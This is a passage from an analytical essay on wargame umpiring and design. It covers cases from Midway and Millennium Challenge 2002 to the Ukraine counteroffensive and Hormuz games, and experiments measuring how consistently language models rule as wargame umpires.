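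Doane is more sympathetic to Ugaki. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway found the same carriers, dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs and missed with every one. Bombers at high altitude could not hit a warship manoeuvring at speed. Dive bombers from the American carriers did the damage. The best evidence we have suggests that the raid in the game should have scored no hits, so Ugaki's ruling of three was wrong, but closer than the nine from the dice roll he overturned.

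The story may not be reliable. No records of the game survived the war, and the account of the nine hits comes from a single witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and co-wrote a book about Midway in 1951. Fuchida was writing for Japanese readers who had lost faith in their wartime leaders. He also got other things wrong. He wrote that the Japanese strike planes were on deck and minutes from take-off when the dive bombers arrived, but official records show they were still in their hangars.

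Doane's defence works well for the bomb hits but less well for the *Kaga*, since a fleet that loses a carrier at Midway doesn't have it for Fiji. Still, a staff might reasonably want to rehearse the later operation at full strength. Fuchida's more serious charge is that Ugaki "frequently intervened to set aside rulings made by the umpires", and that every operation in the games went off without the slightest difficulty. A series of reversals that all favour the chief umpire's own side is much harder to excuse than a single one, which can be a sensible correction, but Fuchida is again our only source.

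So the case is poor evidence that a dishonest ruling lost Japan the battle, but better evidence that the umpiring was badly set up. The chief umpire had a stake in the plan and could overrule the dice without persuading anyone, so even a correct ruling would have looked biased. A more careful umpire could have ruled that the bombers missed and then asked what would have happened if they had been dive bombers.

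### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, American umpires also brought back a sunken fleet, and this time both sides left a record. US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002 because Congress had required it. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, gives the fullest account, based on interviews with most of the senior people involved. The exercise, set in 2007, took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people in a mix of computer simulations and live troop exercises. Its main subject was "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces with far better information than their enemy could win quickly.

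Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a Red team of 90 representing a country resembling Iraq or Iran. A control group under Gary Luck, a retired general, umpired. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, announced beforehand that "this is free play" and that Red could win.

Van Riper had wanted that assurance because of the previous year's exercise. The controllers had told him then that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find the missiles.

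The new exercise had limits from the start, which Van Riper described in a classified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). The controllers moved Blue's fleet into the Gulf before play began and did not let Red lay mines or fire on the ships as they arrived. Red could not start an attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because the controllers lacked the staff to run the game around the clock.

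Blue then sent an eight-point ultimatum ending with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent speedboats full of explosives at the fleet, overwhelming the ships' defences. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships, and quotes Van Riper as saying that it took "five, maybe ten minutes".

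In Zenko's account, Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships. In Van Riper's slightly different account, a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare judged the damage from the simulated hits. The controllers then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

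A fault in the way the models were linked had also favoured Red, because it prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval expert learned of this and removed every hit from an air-launched missile, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*.

Zenko and Van Riper agree that the controllers then went much further than restoring ships. These are some of the orders in Van Riper's report:

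| Date (2002) | What the controllers ordered | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Guidance for Red's forces went to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper | Blue had not "set conditions" for a landing, and the simulation had to match live events |
| 29 July | Red was to switch on air-defence radars and absorb Blue's strikes | The same |
| 29 July | Red could not use nerve gas if Blue invaded | It did not fit the character of Red's commander |
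| 1 August | Red could not use chemical weapons, on a second request | Blue's response would have needed a higher security classification than the exercise had |
| 5 August | Red's troops on two of four disputed islands were to surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | The controllers scripted the location of Red's commander each day until his planned death | Blue's sensors could not find him |

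Zenko adds that Red could not fire at Blue's transport aircraft during the landing. When Van Riper complained, Kernan said, "You are playing out of character." Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander after six days and stayed on as an adviser.

Claims of success could hide all this from outsiders. Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air component, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. Someone who read only his account would not know that Red had to switch on radars, and we don't know whether those were the radars the aircraft struck.

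### The organizers' defence

Kernan defended the event as "first and foremost" an experiment, in which beating Red had never been the main point. He used the phrase at a briefing on 17 September 2002, quoted in the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006). According to the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the event assessed 20 smaller initiatives besides its main concepts, including a system for planning a mission on the way to it, and the command wanted to watch real headquarters use them. Kernan told Zenko he "didn't have a lot of choice" about restoring the sunken fleet. The live troops were available for the landing only during a single 36-hour window. Without the fleet, they would have had nothing to land from, and much of what the command had spent two years preparing would have gone untested.

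This is a good reason to restore the ships. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* adds that failing completely is useful in training because the force can then try again. In the replay, Blue was ready for the speedboats. The article criticizes the limits on Red, and I think that criticism is right, since a second attempt against a free Red would still have been a test.

The defence fails once anyone treats Blue's later victory as evidence for the concepts, as officials did when they told the press that the exercise had validated all eleven major ones. The trade magazine SIGNAL also reported that it had "tested and validated" them. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he "absolutely" believed that nobody had rigged it. But in its own final report, which Zenko quotes, the command conceded that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained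 to the point where the end state was scripted". A scripted victory can show that the planning software worked and that the headquarters could communicate, but not whether rapid decisive operations would beat an enemy who fights back.

Van Riper was not neutral either. He already distrusted the concepts and set out to win. But his report rates each constraint's effect on the assessment separately, and it rates several as minor. He concluded that the command could present the event only as a training exercise, which is fairly close to what Kernan was saying by September.

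The opening attack is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It exposed a possibility that Blue had not prepared for, but it doesn't prove that a real fleet would have sunk. The simulation had at least one serious fault, and the controllers had placed the ships in the Gulf before play began. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and said that everyone had learned from the attack.

Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* goes much further and treats the exercise as an accurate forecast of the 2026 war. The war did resemble the exercise in some ways. For example, Iranian units acted on orders given in advance, much as Van Riper's did. But by the same account, the United States and Israel struck first and destroyed most of Iran's conventional fleet before it could sail, so the surprise attack that made the game famous did not happen.

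Restoring lost ships does little harm if the first result stays in the record where others can examine it. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon released part of Van Riper's report only eleven years after the Archive's fellow Nate Jones requested it in 2013.

### A language model helps with the rulings

Replacing an umpire like Ugaki with a language model doesn't remove the pressure on rulings. The model has no career to protect or admiral to please, but people still choose it, write its instructions and decide whether to accept its rulings. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution told the Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* that sponsors often pay for a game with a result already in mind. A group of wargamers at the Naval War College argued in War on the Rocks that adding technology to a game does not necessarily make its analysis more rigorous.

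The US Army War College has tried language models as assistants to its umpires. Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield of the college described the trial in War Room in September 2025. Over three days, student teams played the United States and China in a war over Taiwan. The first day covered a six-month crisis and the last covered 72 hours of fighting. On each turn, a team briefed the faculty and handed in a written plan, usually five to ten pages long.

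The faculty gave a language model both plans, the scenario and material from the college's courses. The model identified where the plans collided and recommended an outcome. In large battles, the faculty decided who won and the model filled in the losses. After one Chinese assault, its report described a failed southern landing, with about 70 percent of two amphibious brigades lost, and a northern beachhead held by roughly one brigade at about 40 percent of its strength. The faculty edited these reports, partly because they sometimes contained fabrications. They also changed outcomes to give students particular problems, such as recovering a disabled ship.

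The instructors had deliberately given the model no criteria for judging the plans. It used three: how each plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how well it combined land, sea, air and other forces, and how it used allies. Spahr and colleagues note that these generally mirror the curriculum, which isn't surprising, since the model had been given the course material. A plan could therefore do well by sounding like the course. That may be fine in a classroom, but it would be a serious flaw in a game meant to test whether the course is right about war.

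Spahr and colleagues call the results "universally positive", and the game let students spend their time on planning instead of rules. They didn't measure whether the rulings were consistent. Different groups used different commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The college hopes to run the game for 400 students in 24 seminars, and two seminars could submit the same plan and get different outcomes.

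### The same umpire, asked twice

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much AI rulings vary. Daniel Epstein, a researcher at Monash University, also runs the Long Game Project, a consultancy that designs wargames. The experiment used one of the consultancy's exercises, about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. The players followed a fixed script. There were nine games of 42 actions each, which gave 378 actions to rule on.

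For each action, the player claimed odds of success and listed points for and against. The umpire turned these into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded with 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

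Epstein kept every die roll fixed and changed only the umpire. The rigid rulings came from a formula. AI judges made the semi-rigid rulings, using that formula as a starting point, and made the free rulings without it. Epstein then had the judges rule again on the same actions to measure their noise floor, the share of outcomes that changed the second time.

Suppose an umpire rules on 20 actions today and again tomorrow, and 3 of the rulings change. The noise floor is then 15 percent. Now suppose a second, equally changeable umpire rules on the same 20 actions and disagrees with the first on 4. We would expect about 3 disagreements even if both umpires judged in the same way, so only about 1 of the 4 suggests a real difference between them.

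Epstein's results, as shares of outcomes that changed, were:

| Change | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini replaces Opus | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Part of the replacement effect above the noise floor | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |

Under free judgment, asking the same model again changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another company's model. The method affected consistency more than the choice of judge did. Nine games are too few to be sure that the remaining gap of about 3 points between the two models is real.

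A judge that starts from a fixed number should vary less than one that starts from nothing, so some of the semi-rigid judges' steadiness is expected. But copying the formula doesn't fully explain it. Opus was steadier than Gemini, even though it kept the formula's target in only 16 percent of its rulings and Gemini did so in 93 percent.

Noise in the model's rulings also gives power to whoever runs the game. A sponsor who dislikes a free ruling can rerun the model with the same instructions and may get the opposite answer. Ugaki had to overrule the dice in front of other officers, but a rerun leaves no record unless someone keeps every version.

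### Forty changed outcomes and a difference of eight

A common remedy for an erratic judge is a panel. Epstein had four models from four developers rule separately on each action and took the median. Compared with the rulebook, the panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279.

Actions succeeded 72 percent of the time under the rulebook and 74 percent under the panel, so someone who checked for bias by comparing success rates would probably have looked no further. But it matters a great deal in a wargame which actions succeed. If Blue's landing fails and its cyberattack works, the total is the same as if the results were reversed, but the war would go differently. Epstein did not run the panel a second time, so we can't tell how many of the 40 changes were noise.

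The panel also gave no useful warning of its own mistakes. Epstein had expected the panel to depart from the rulebook more often when its members disagreed widely, but the rate was about the same whether they disagreed or not. The members could also answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

A changed ruling matters more when a finding rests on few rulings. One of the exercise's four published findings, that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, rested on only 15 of the 378 rulings. The published count was 6 of the 9 games. The panel raised it to 9, and each of the four judges that Epstein ran twice gave a different count the second time. Another finding, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all 9 games on every umpire's first run and in 8 on one rerun.

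These figures probably understate how much an umpire can affect a whole game. Epstein's players followed their script whatever the ruling, while real players would have reacted to an early change and might have chosen different moves later. Epstein kept the script fixed on purpose, because the umpire's effect would otherwise have been impossible to separate from the players' responses to it.

### Why a steady umpire can still be wrong

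In Perla's terms, a low noise floor is evidence of reliability, not validity. An umpire who always rules for Blue has a noise floor of zero. The damage rules at Newport that left out lucky hits also had a noise floor of zero, however many times the students played.

Epstein's rulebook, for example, applies the same formula every time, but the formula sets the target from the odds that the player claims. A player who claims 90 percent instead of 60 lowers the target from 9 to 3 without improving the plan. The semi-rigid judges started from this formula, and their targets followed the players' claims more closely than the free judges' targets did, so some of their steadiness may have come from relying on those claims.

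A high noise floor, however, does imply a minimum error rate. If every action has one correct outcome on a given roll, then whenever two runs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. On that assumption, Opus under free judgment was wrong in at least 8 percent of its rulings on average, which is half of its noise floor. Under semi-rigid rules, the minimum is about 1.5 percent. The noise floor doesn't imply a maximum error rate, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

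The experiment doesn't show which rulings were right, as Epstein acknowledges. The players claimed an average 58.5 percent chance of success for their actions, and every umpire gave them better odds, from 67 to 77 percent. The umpires may have been too generous or the players too modest. The experiment has no human rulings for comparison yet, but Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. Their rulings will also contain some noise.

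## What the game assumes and what it leaves out

Before an umpire rules on anything, the designers of a game have decided what forces each side has, how well those forces fight and which events can happen. Even a fair and consistent umpire will give wrong answers if the designers got these things wrong. Different kinds of design mistakes need different remedies.

A staff gaming a river crossing can make three kinds of error. The first is a wrong input, such as entering 40 boats when only 10 will arrive in time. Anyone who learns the true number can correct it and play again under the same rules. The second is a wrong rule, such as letting a boat cross under fire in ten minutes when it really takes forty. The game will then give wrong results even with perfect inputs. The third is an excluded scenario, such as the enemy opening an upstream dam that isn't in the game. Playing again won't reveal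 this omission unless a player happens to suggest opening the dam and the umpire allows it.

### Eight games before a counteroffensive

In early 2023, American, British and Ukrainian officers held eight major tabletop wargames to plan an offensive against the Russian army in southern Ukraine. The Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* gives the fullest account of what they expected, based on interviews with more than 30 senior officials. The plan was for Ukrainian forces to drive south to the Sea of Azov and cut Russia's land route to Crimea. In the games' best case, they would reach the sea in 60 to 90 days. US military officials were confident that a frontal attack with armoured vehicles could work with the troops and weapons Ukraine had, but American intelligence agencies gave the offensive only a 50-50 chance.

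The original plan was demanding. It called for twelve brigades to break through on a 30-kilometre front and isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days, according to *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024). If the brigades moved fast enough, they would have to beat only six Russian regiments before the rest could react.

The attack began on 7 June. The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* reports that the 47th Mechanized Brigade had 24 hours to advance nearly nine miles to the village of Robotyne. On the fourth day, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's top commander, stopped the armoured assaults and sent infantry forward on foot in groups of about ten. The capture of Robotyne was announced on 28 August. After nearly six months, the army had advanced about 12 miles. The U.S. Army's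 *Blocked and Bloodied* puts losses in the main advance at 518 vehicles, 91 of them tanks.

The Ukrainians lacked much of what the planners had counted on. American troops often train for more than a year to combine infantry, tanks, artillery and engineers in one attack, but the plan allowed the Ukrainians only a few months. About 70 percent of the 47th Brigade had never been in combat, because Ukraine's commanders had kept their experienced brigades at the front and sent new ones abroad to train.

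The brigade expected far fewer mines than it found. A captured Russian map of one area, about four miles by four, listed more than 20,000. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the army had received only 15 percent of the equipment it needed to clear paths through the minefields remotely. Another official said that some 60 percent of the mine-clearing equipment it did have was out of action within days.

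The attackers also had little or no air support, which a NATO army would have considered essential. Russian helicopters and drones attacked the vehicles that had piled up behind the mine-clearers. American instructors at the training ground in Germany at first turned down the soldiers' request to practise with their own drones, because the programme was already fixed, but added drones later. Western planners also expected too much of precision-guided shells and rockets, which Russia had learned to jam.

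Watling and colleagues interviewed participants in the games in April and May 2023, before the offensive began, and report that the games had identified both Russian aviation and the minefields as serious problems. The dates rule out hindsight. The governments involved nevertheless went ahead without the equipment needed to deal with these problems. Ukraine's partners were still sending mine-clearing vehicles in August, and crews weren't ready to use them until October. American missiles that could hit Russian helicopters at their airfields also arrived only in October. A senior Ukrainian officer concluded afterwards that wargaming "doesn't work", partly because drones and other new technology had changed the battlefield, but that verdict is too harsh given that the games were right about mines and helicopters.

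The estimate of 60 to 90 days depended on conditions that were mostly not met. Euromaidan Press' *Zaluzhnyi now blames Zelenskyy for the counteroffensive. He wasn't always so sure* (2026) draws on a New York Times investigation which found that President Zelenskyy gave five of the twelve new brigades to General Oleksandr Syrskyi for an attack near Bakhmut, in the east, leaving seven for the main attack. Syrskyi says he had only two brigades near Bakhmut. Russia's force in Ukraine also grew from about 200,000 troops in the autumn of 2022 to about 420,000 by June 2023, with roughly twice as many tanks and guns, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures.

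The best-case estimate of 60 to 90 days also seems to have later been presented as a timetable, with no mention that it was a best case. In its second article, The Washington Post describes the offensive as "designed to reach the Sea of Azov within two to three months".

### Wrong inputs or a wrong rule?

American and Ukrainian officials still disagree about why the offensive failed. The Americans say that Ukraine spread its forces over three lines of attack instead of one, did too little ground reconnaissance, and failed to advance while its artillery was firing. The Ukrainians say that they had no air cover, that weapons came late, and that drones had made massed armour hopeless. One told the Post that equipment on the battlefield survives for a minute at most.

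The American complaint is mostly about the games' inputs, because the games had favoured a single massed attack and Ukraine made a different one. The Ukrainian complaint about drones is that the games' rule was wrong, because massed armour no longer breaks through a prepared line even when the attacker does everything right.

There is evidence for both. Watling and colleagues think a breakthrough to Tokmak was possible with the original concentration and speed. They also doubt that anyone could have built Ukraine an effective air force in time, which weakens the complaint about jets. But the deputy head of the Ukrainian armed forces' Central Research Institute wrote in March 2026 that three or four more brigades would not have achieved even the nearest tactical goals. In October 2023 the Russians massed four brigades on a narrow front at Avdiivka, lost heavily and switched to infantry, much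 as the Ukrainians had done. They eventually took the town, after four months.

Both expert judgments come from interested parties. Watling and colleagues wrote with the Ukrainian General Staff and say their analysis is not impartial. The research institute belongs to an army that Syrskyi commanded by then. The inputs were clearly wrong, and the rule may well have been wrong too. The Marine Corps Association's *Prospects for Ukraine in 2024–2027* points out that the West has never fought a war in which both sides deny each other the air, so whoever decided how fast a brigade could cross a minefield in such a war had little experience to go on. But the offensive can't show whether the rule was wrong, because Ukraine never made the attack that the games had favoured.

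Some people had not needed a game to doubt the inputs. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who had built up the American partnership with Ukraine's planners, argued that Ukraine should spend another year raising and training brigades before attacking. Zaluzhnyi's planning deputy agreed, and recalled that nobody else liked the advice.

### RAND's games about the Baltic states

RAND's games about a Russian invasion of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are a clearer example of doubtful rules. RAND, an American research institute, ran the games between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015 and called the findings "unambiguous". Shlapak and Johnson (2016) summarized them for a wider audience in *Outnumbered, Outranged, and Outgunned*. They wrote that if Russia attacked at short notice, its forces could reach the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in 36 to 60 hours.

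RAND got this confident result from a map-based game it had built to deal with uncertainty. In a passage quoted by The Dupuy Institute, RAND explained that existing models were "ill-suited to represent the many unknowns and uncertainties" of such a campaign. The researcher Cindy Regnier later objected that RAND had presented the game as if it were as credible as science. RAND's team responded to the analyst Michael Kofman's 2016 criticism with *In Defense of a Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), which argued from what the games suggested "in aggregate". That answers the worry that one game was a fluke, but not Perla's point that the games may share assumptions.

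In February 2022 the Russian army performed much worse than it had in the games. A few months later, a group of RAND researchers who had designed and run the games compared them with the war. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) presents their conclusions. The Russian force was worse equipped and worse trained than expected, and it couldn't do on a large scale what it had done on a small scale in Syria and the Donbas. It also had trouble with supplies almost from the start, which made the researchers question whether a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals was feasible at all.

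These are faults in the rules, so a designer could count every Russian tank correctly and still be wrong about how far the tanks get before running out of fuel. Scaling up from a small operation is an especially tempting mistake, because that operation may be the only evidence there is. If one battalion advances 50 kilometres a day with all the fuel trucks it wants, it doesn't follow that thirty battalions can do so on the same few roads.

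The researchers had some good reasons for not concluding that their games had simply been wrong. In the Baltic games, the Russians greatly outnumbered the defenders. The games also assumed that Moscow would prepare seriously for a war with NATO, whereas it planned the invasion of Ukraine expecting resistance to collapse. The invasion is therefore only a partial test of the Baltic forecast, which nobody has been able to check directly. However, the researchers were reviewing their own work, in what they describe as the proceedings of internal discussions.

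They also warned against overcorrecting. They wrote that it would be unwise to assume that Russia, once it rebuilds its forces, will again expect an enemy who won't fight. A designer embarrassed by having rated Russian units too highly may be tempted to write a rule that makes them always perform badly, based on only one year of poor performance.

Ukraine's planners seem to have made much the same mistake in 2023. When it became clear that they could not concentrate their forces as planned, they hoped the shock of the attack would make the Russians break, as they had near Kharkiv the previous autumn. Watling and colleagues think the planners wrongly attributed that collapse to low morale, when the cause was a shortage of Russian troops. By June 2023 Russia had plenty of troops in prepared positions, and it knew from leaks where the attack would come.

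Gentile and colleagues recommend that designers explain the reasons for their assumptions to everyone who will draw lessons from a game. This would have helped with Kharkiv. A later user given only the rule "Russian units break under shock" can't tell when it no longer holds. If the designer instead writes "Russian units near Kharkiv broke because they were too thinly spread, September 2022", the user can check whether the units are still too thinly spread.

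A wrong rule is harder to catch when nearly everyone believes it. *Strange Debacle* (Dougherty 2022) says that most defence analysts and Russia experts expected a quick Russian victory in Ukraine. A second game by a different team would probably have drawn on the same experts, so its agreement with the first would have been weak evidence that either was right.

### The closure that two exercises left out

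The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. In 2026 it closed completely. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* reports that a complete closure had been considered and rejected as a scenario for at least two major exercises on oil disruptions.

SAFE, an American nonprofit concerned with energy security, ran one of them in 2007. Sam Ori, who worked on it, recalled that the idea of a full closure "was laughed out of the room". The group thought it could never happen and that including it would look alarmist. The other exercise was a 2022 task force on how to use strategic oil reserves in a crisis, led by representatives of countries in the International Energy Agency (IEA). Landon Derentz, a member, said the task force left the closure out because it had never happened and would have required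 a global response far beyond what the agency could coordinate.

Leaving an event out because "it has never happened" is a judgment about probability, and a weak one for a strait that ships had to pass within reach of Iranian weapons. Leaving it out because "we could not cope with it" has nothing to do with probability, though it may be sensible in a drill, since people learn little from practising a response they don't have. But if the exercise is meant to test whether the reserves are adequate, finding that they aren't would be the most important result it could produce.

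The IEA disputes that it ignored the danger. A spokesperson and a former senior official told Axios that the agency had long considered a closed strait in its emergency planning, including in 2019. Derentz agreed that the 2022 task force was a separate exercise with a narrower purpose. The reply is fair, because no single exercise can include everything, but readers of the task force's results would have needed to know that the worst case was considered elsewhere. Armed forces had also modelled fighting around the strait, but usually without energy planners, so even people who had studied the closure may not have studied its economic cost.

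An exercise that included the closure in 2007 might still have forecast badly. In SAFE's milder scenario, oil reached $165 a barrel after a year. About two months into the real closure it was around $100, and it then rose to $126. Ori expected people's view of the crisis to change if it went on for another three months. The American economy also depends much less on oil than it did in 2007. Even with the wrong price, the exercise might well have been useful, because participants would have had to work out who would do what.

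Games across a whole field can leave out the same thing. Breeze (2025), in *The Art of War(games)*, reviewed publicly available games about a war between the United States and China and noted a lack of games that lasted longer than 30 days. However often people play such games, they can't show what happens when the missiles run out in the third month. Breeze also thinks the games understate how fast a modern war uses up weapons, an input error that their short duration helps to hide.

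### Why 10,000 runs can mislead more than 25

The main attraction of AI players is that a staff can run a game thousands of times. Averaging the results tends to cancel out random errors, such as a good roll of the dice or an odd decision by Red, because they push some runs up and others down. It does not reduce a shared bias, which pushes every run the same way.

Suppose a plan has a 30 percent chance of success in the real world. Every run of the game treats the brigades as fully trained, which they aren't, and this raises the plan's success rate to 60 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error on a success rate *p* after *n* runs is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.6 and 25 runs, this is 1.96 × √(0.24/25), or 19 percentage points. The last column below combines the 30-point bias with the random error (the square root of 0.3² + 0.24/*n*).

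| Runs | Expected result | Range | Typical distance from the true 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% ± 30 | 30% to 90% | 34 points |
| 25 | 60% ± 19 | 41% to 79% | 32 points |
| 100 | 60% ± 10 | 50% to 70% | 30 points |
| 10,000 | 60% ± 1 | 59% to 61% | 30 points |

Going from 25 runs to 10,000 makes the margin of error twenty times smaller but brings the answer less than two points closer to the truth. The range from ten runs is wide enough that it barely includes the right answer, while the range from 10,000 runs is far from it.

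The arithmetic is correct in every row, but "plus or minus 1" describes how well the staff knows its own game, and a commander will naturally read it as a statement about the war. Extra runs can deepen this false confidence by narrowing the range. Someone who sees 41 to 79 percent will probably ask what else is known, but may not ask if the range is 59 to 61 percent.

Averaging many rulings by AI umpires would likewise remove most of the noise that Epstein measured but none of the bias. If one language model plays Blue, plays Red and umpires, any error in what it has learned about Russian logistics, for example, can enter every run through all three roles. Using several models should help to the extent that their mistakes differ, but much of their training text is the same.

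### Varying the assumptions

A good reply to these criticisms is that the assumptions don't have to stay fixed. If a staff changes them from run to run, a large number of runs can show how the results depend on the assumptions, which a few human games could not.

Ukraine's offensive is a good example. Before it began, people involved in the planning already had doubts or disagreements about at least five things:

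- whether the mine-clearing equipment would arrive
- whether twelve brigades would attack in the south or fewer
- whether the attack would start in April or June
- whether anything would stop the Russian helicopters
- whether the brigades had trained for long enough

With two possible answers to each, there are 32 combinations, which is more than eight games can cover. A staff with AI players could run each combination 400 times, for a total of 12,800 games, and estimate the success rate in each to within about 5 percentage points.

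The staff should then avoid averaging the results. Suppose the plan succeeds in 60 percent of runs with trained brigades and 30 percent with untrained ones. If half the runs used each assumption, the overall success rate is 45 percent, but this only reflects how the staff divided up the runs. It is more useful to know that training doubles the chance of success. The commander then has a reason to find out how well trained the brigades are, since more runs cannot show this.

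This only works if someone has written the assumptions down in a form that can be changed. In a traditional computer model, most of them are numbers in a file. In a game run by a language model, many come from what the model learned in training about how fast armour moves or how soldiers behave under fire, and no list of them exists. The designers would have to set the important ones by explicit rules instead of relying on the model.

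They would then have to check that changing an assumption changes the rulings. One simple test is to take away all of Blue's mine-clearing equipment and see whether its tanks still cross the minefield on schedule. If they do, the new assumption has not affected the umpire's rulings. If the results do change, the cause may still be the wording of the new assumption rather than its content, since models can react to differences in wording that should not matter.

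The ranges have to come from outside the game and be wide enough, but the people who most need a wide range are often too certain to choose one. A staff that was sure of its intelligence in late 2022 might have varied the number of Russian troops between 180,000 and 220,000. Every run would then have been wrong by about half, no matter how many the staff did.

Assumptions also tend to fail together. Late deliveries in 2023 left the brigades less time to train and gave Russia more time to lay mines. A staff that varied one assumption at a time might have found that the offensive could survive any single setback, but it faced several at once.

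Breeze makes a similar point about Nimitz's remark that the war had been played out at Newport "in so many different ways" that almost nothing in it came as a surprise. Breeze argues that the variety of the games deserves as much attention as the lack of surprises. Ten thousand runs from the same starting assumptions would not have that variety.

### Do language models widen the range of scenarios?

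Varying the assumptions can't bring back a scenario that nobody put on the list. A language model may help supply the missing ones, since it can propose a hundred ways for a plan to fail in a few minutes. It is also not subject to ridicule from colleagues, and by Ori's account the fear of looking alarmist had a lot to do with SAFE's decision in 2007.

But a model trained on what people have written also learns which possibilities they dismissed. Before 2026, many experts considered a full closure of Hormuz barely credible. A model trained on their writing might, much as they did, mention the closure when asked for extreme cases but omit it when asked for a realistic exercise.

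Hogan and Brennen's AI umpire added riots to the game on request. It is encouraging that a single sentence in the instructions can widen the range of events, but somebody had to think of adding it. Riots are also a fairly familiar kind of surprise, so we can't tell from this example whether a model would come up with something that an experienced staff had missed.

A staff could test at little expense how much a model's list of ways a plan might fail differs from its own. It would write down every failure it could think of, ask the model to do the same without seeing that list, and count the serious failures that appear on only one list. Using a past crisis that began after the model's training ended would make the test stricter, because the staff could check whether the model's list included what actually happened.

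Even a good list might not have changed the outcome in these cases. The officers who planned Ukraine's offensive had identified the mines and the helicopters, and the group in 2007 had thought of the closure and struck it out. Ori remembers the discussion as "Come on guys, it has to be credible", which would have looked rather weak in writing. A simple safeguard would be to make whoever removes a scenario write down the reason and sign it.

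## Why some accurate warnings were acted on and others were not

Ukraine's offensive showed that a game can give an accurate warning without its sponsors acting on it in time. Leaders use a game when it changes a decision they make.

The US Navy acted on an apparently accurate warning in 1933, when it gave up its planned dash to Manila after Van Auken pointed out the lack of dry docks. Thirty years later, officials in Washington received several good warnings about Vietnam but went ahead with the bombing.

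### The Sigma games

Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran ten games about Southeast Asia under the name Sigma. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a historians' discussion of the games, describes how teams of officials played governments and sent their military and political moves in writing to a control team, which acted as umpire.

The 1962 game was mainly about Laos. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, quote its Red team, which wanted "to win even though it might take years" and thought Blue only wanted to avoid losing. The lesson at the time was that American troops sent into such a war would "be there for some time".

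By early 1964, officials had a more specific plan to test. Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, argued that North Vietnam now had industry to lose. He thought that if the United States threatened to bomb it, the North would call off the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. In March, President Johnson ordered the armed forces to prepare to begin such bombing on 30 days' notice.

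The first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* records three teams of about 15 players, two moves and free adjudication. Blue bombed the North, and the North sent more troops south. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who saw the end of the game in person, recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that Blue ended up with two bad choices. It could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility.

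The Pentagon played again in September with much more senior people, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. By Ford's account, the outcome was similar and just as depressing.

The games are famous for how close their dates were to the real ones. In the games, Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, and the real landing was on 8 March. The bombing campaign, which the games had starting in early spring, began on 2 March. The games also forecast that the war would require more than 500,000 American troops and cause mass protests at home.

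The dates are probably the least impressive part of the forecast. Some of the officials in the September game were about to advise the president on the same decisions, so its forecast of American moves was close to a statement of what they were inclined to do. The games also correctly forecast Hanoi's response to bombing, which was much harder to predict. The real campaign lasted more than three years, and the North did not give up the war.

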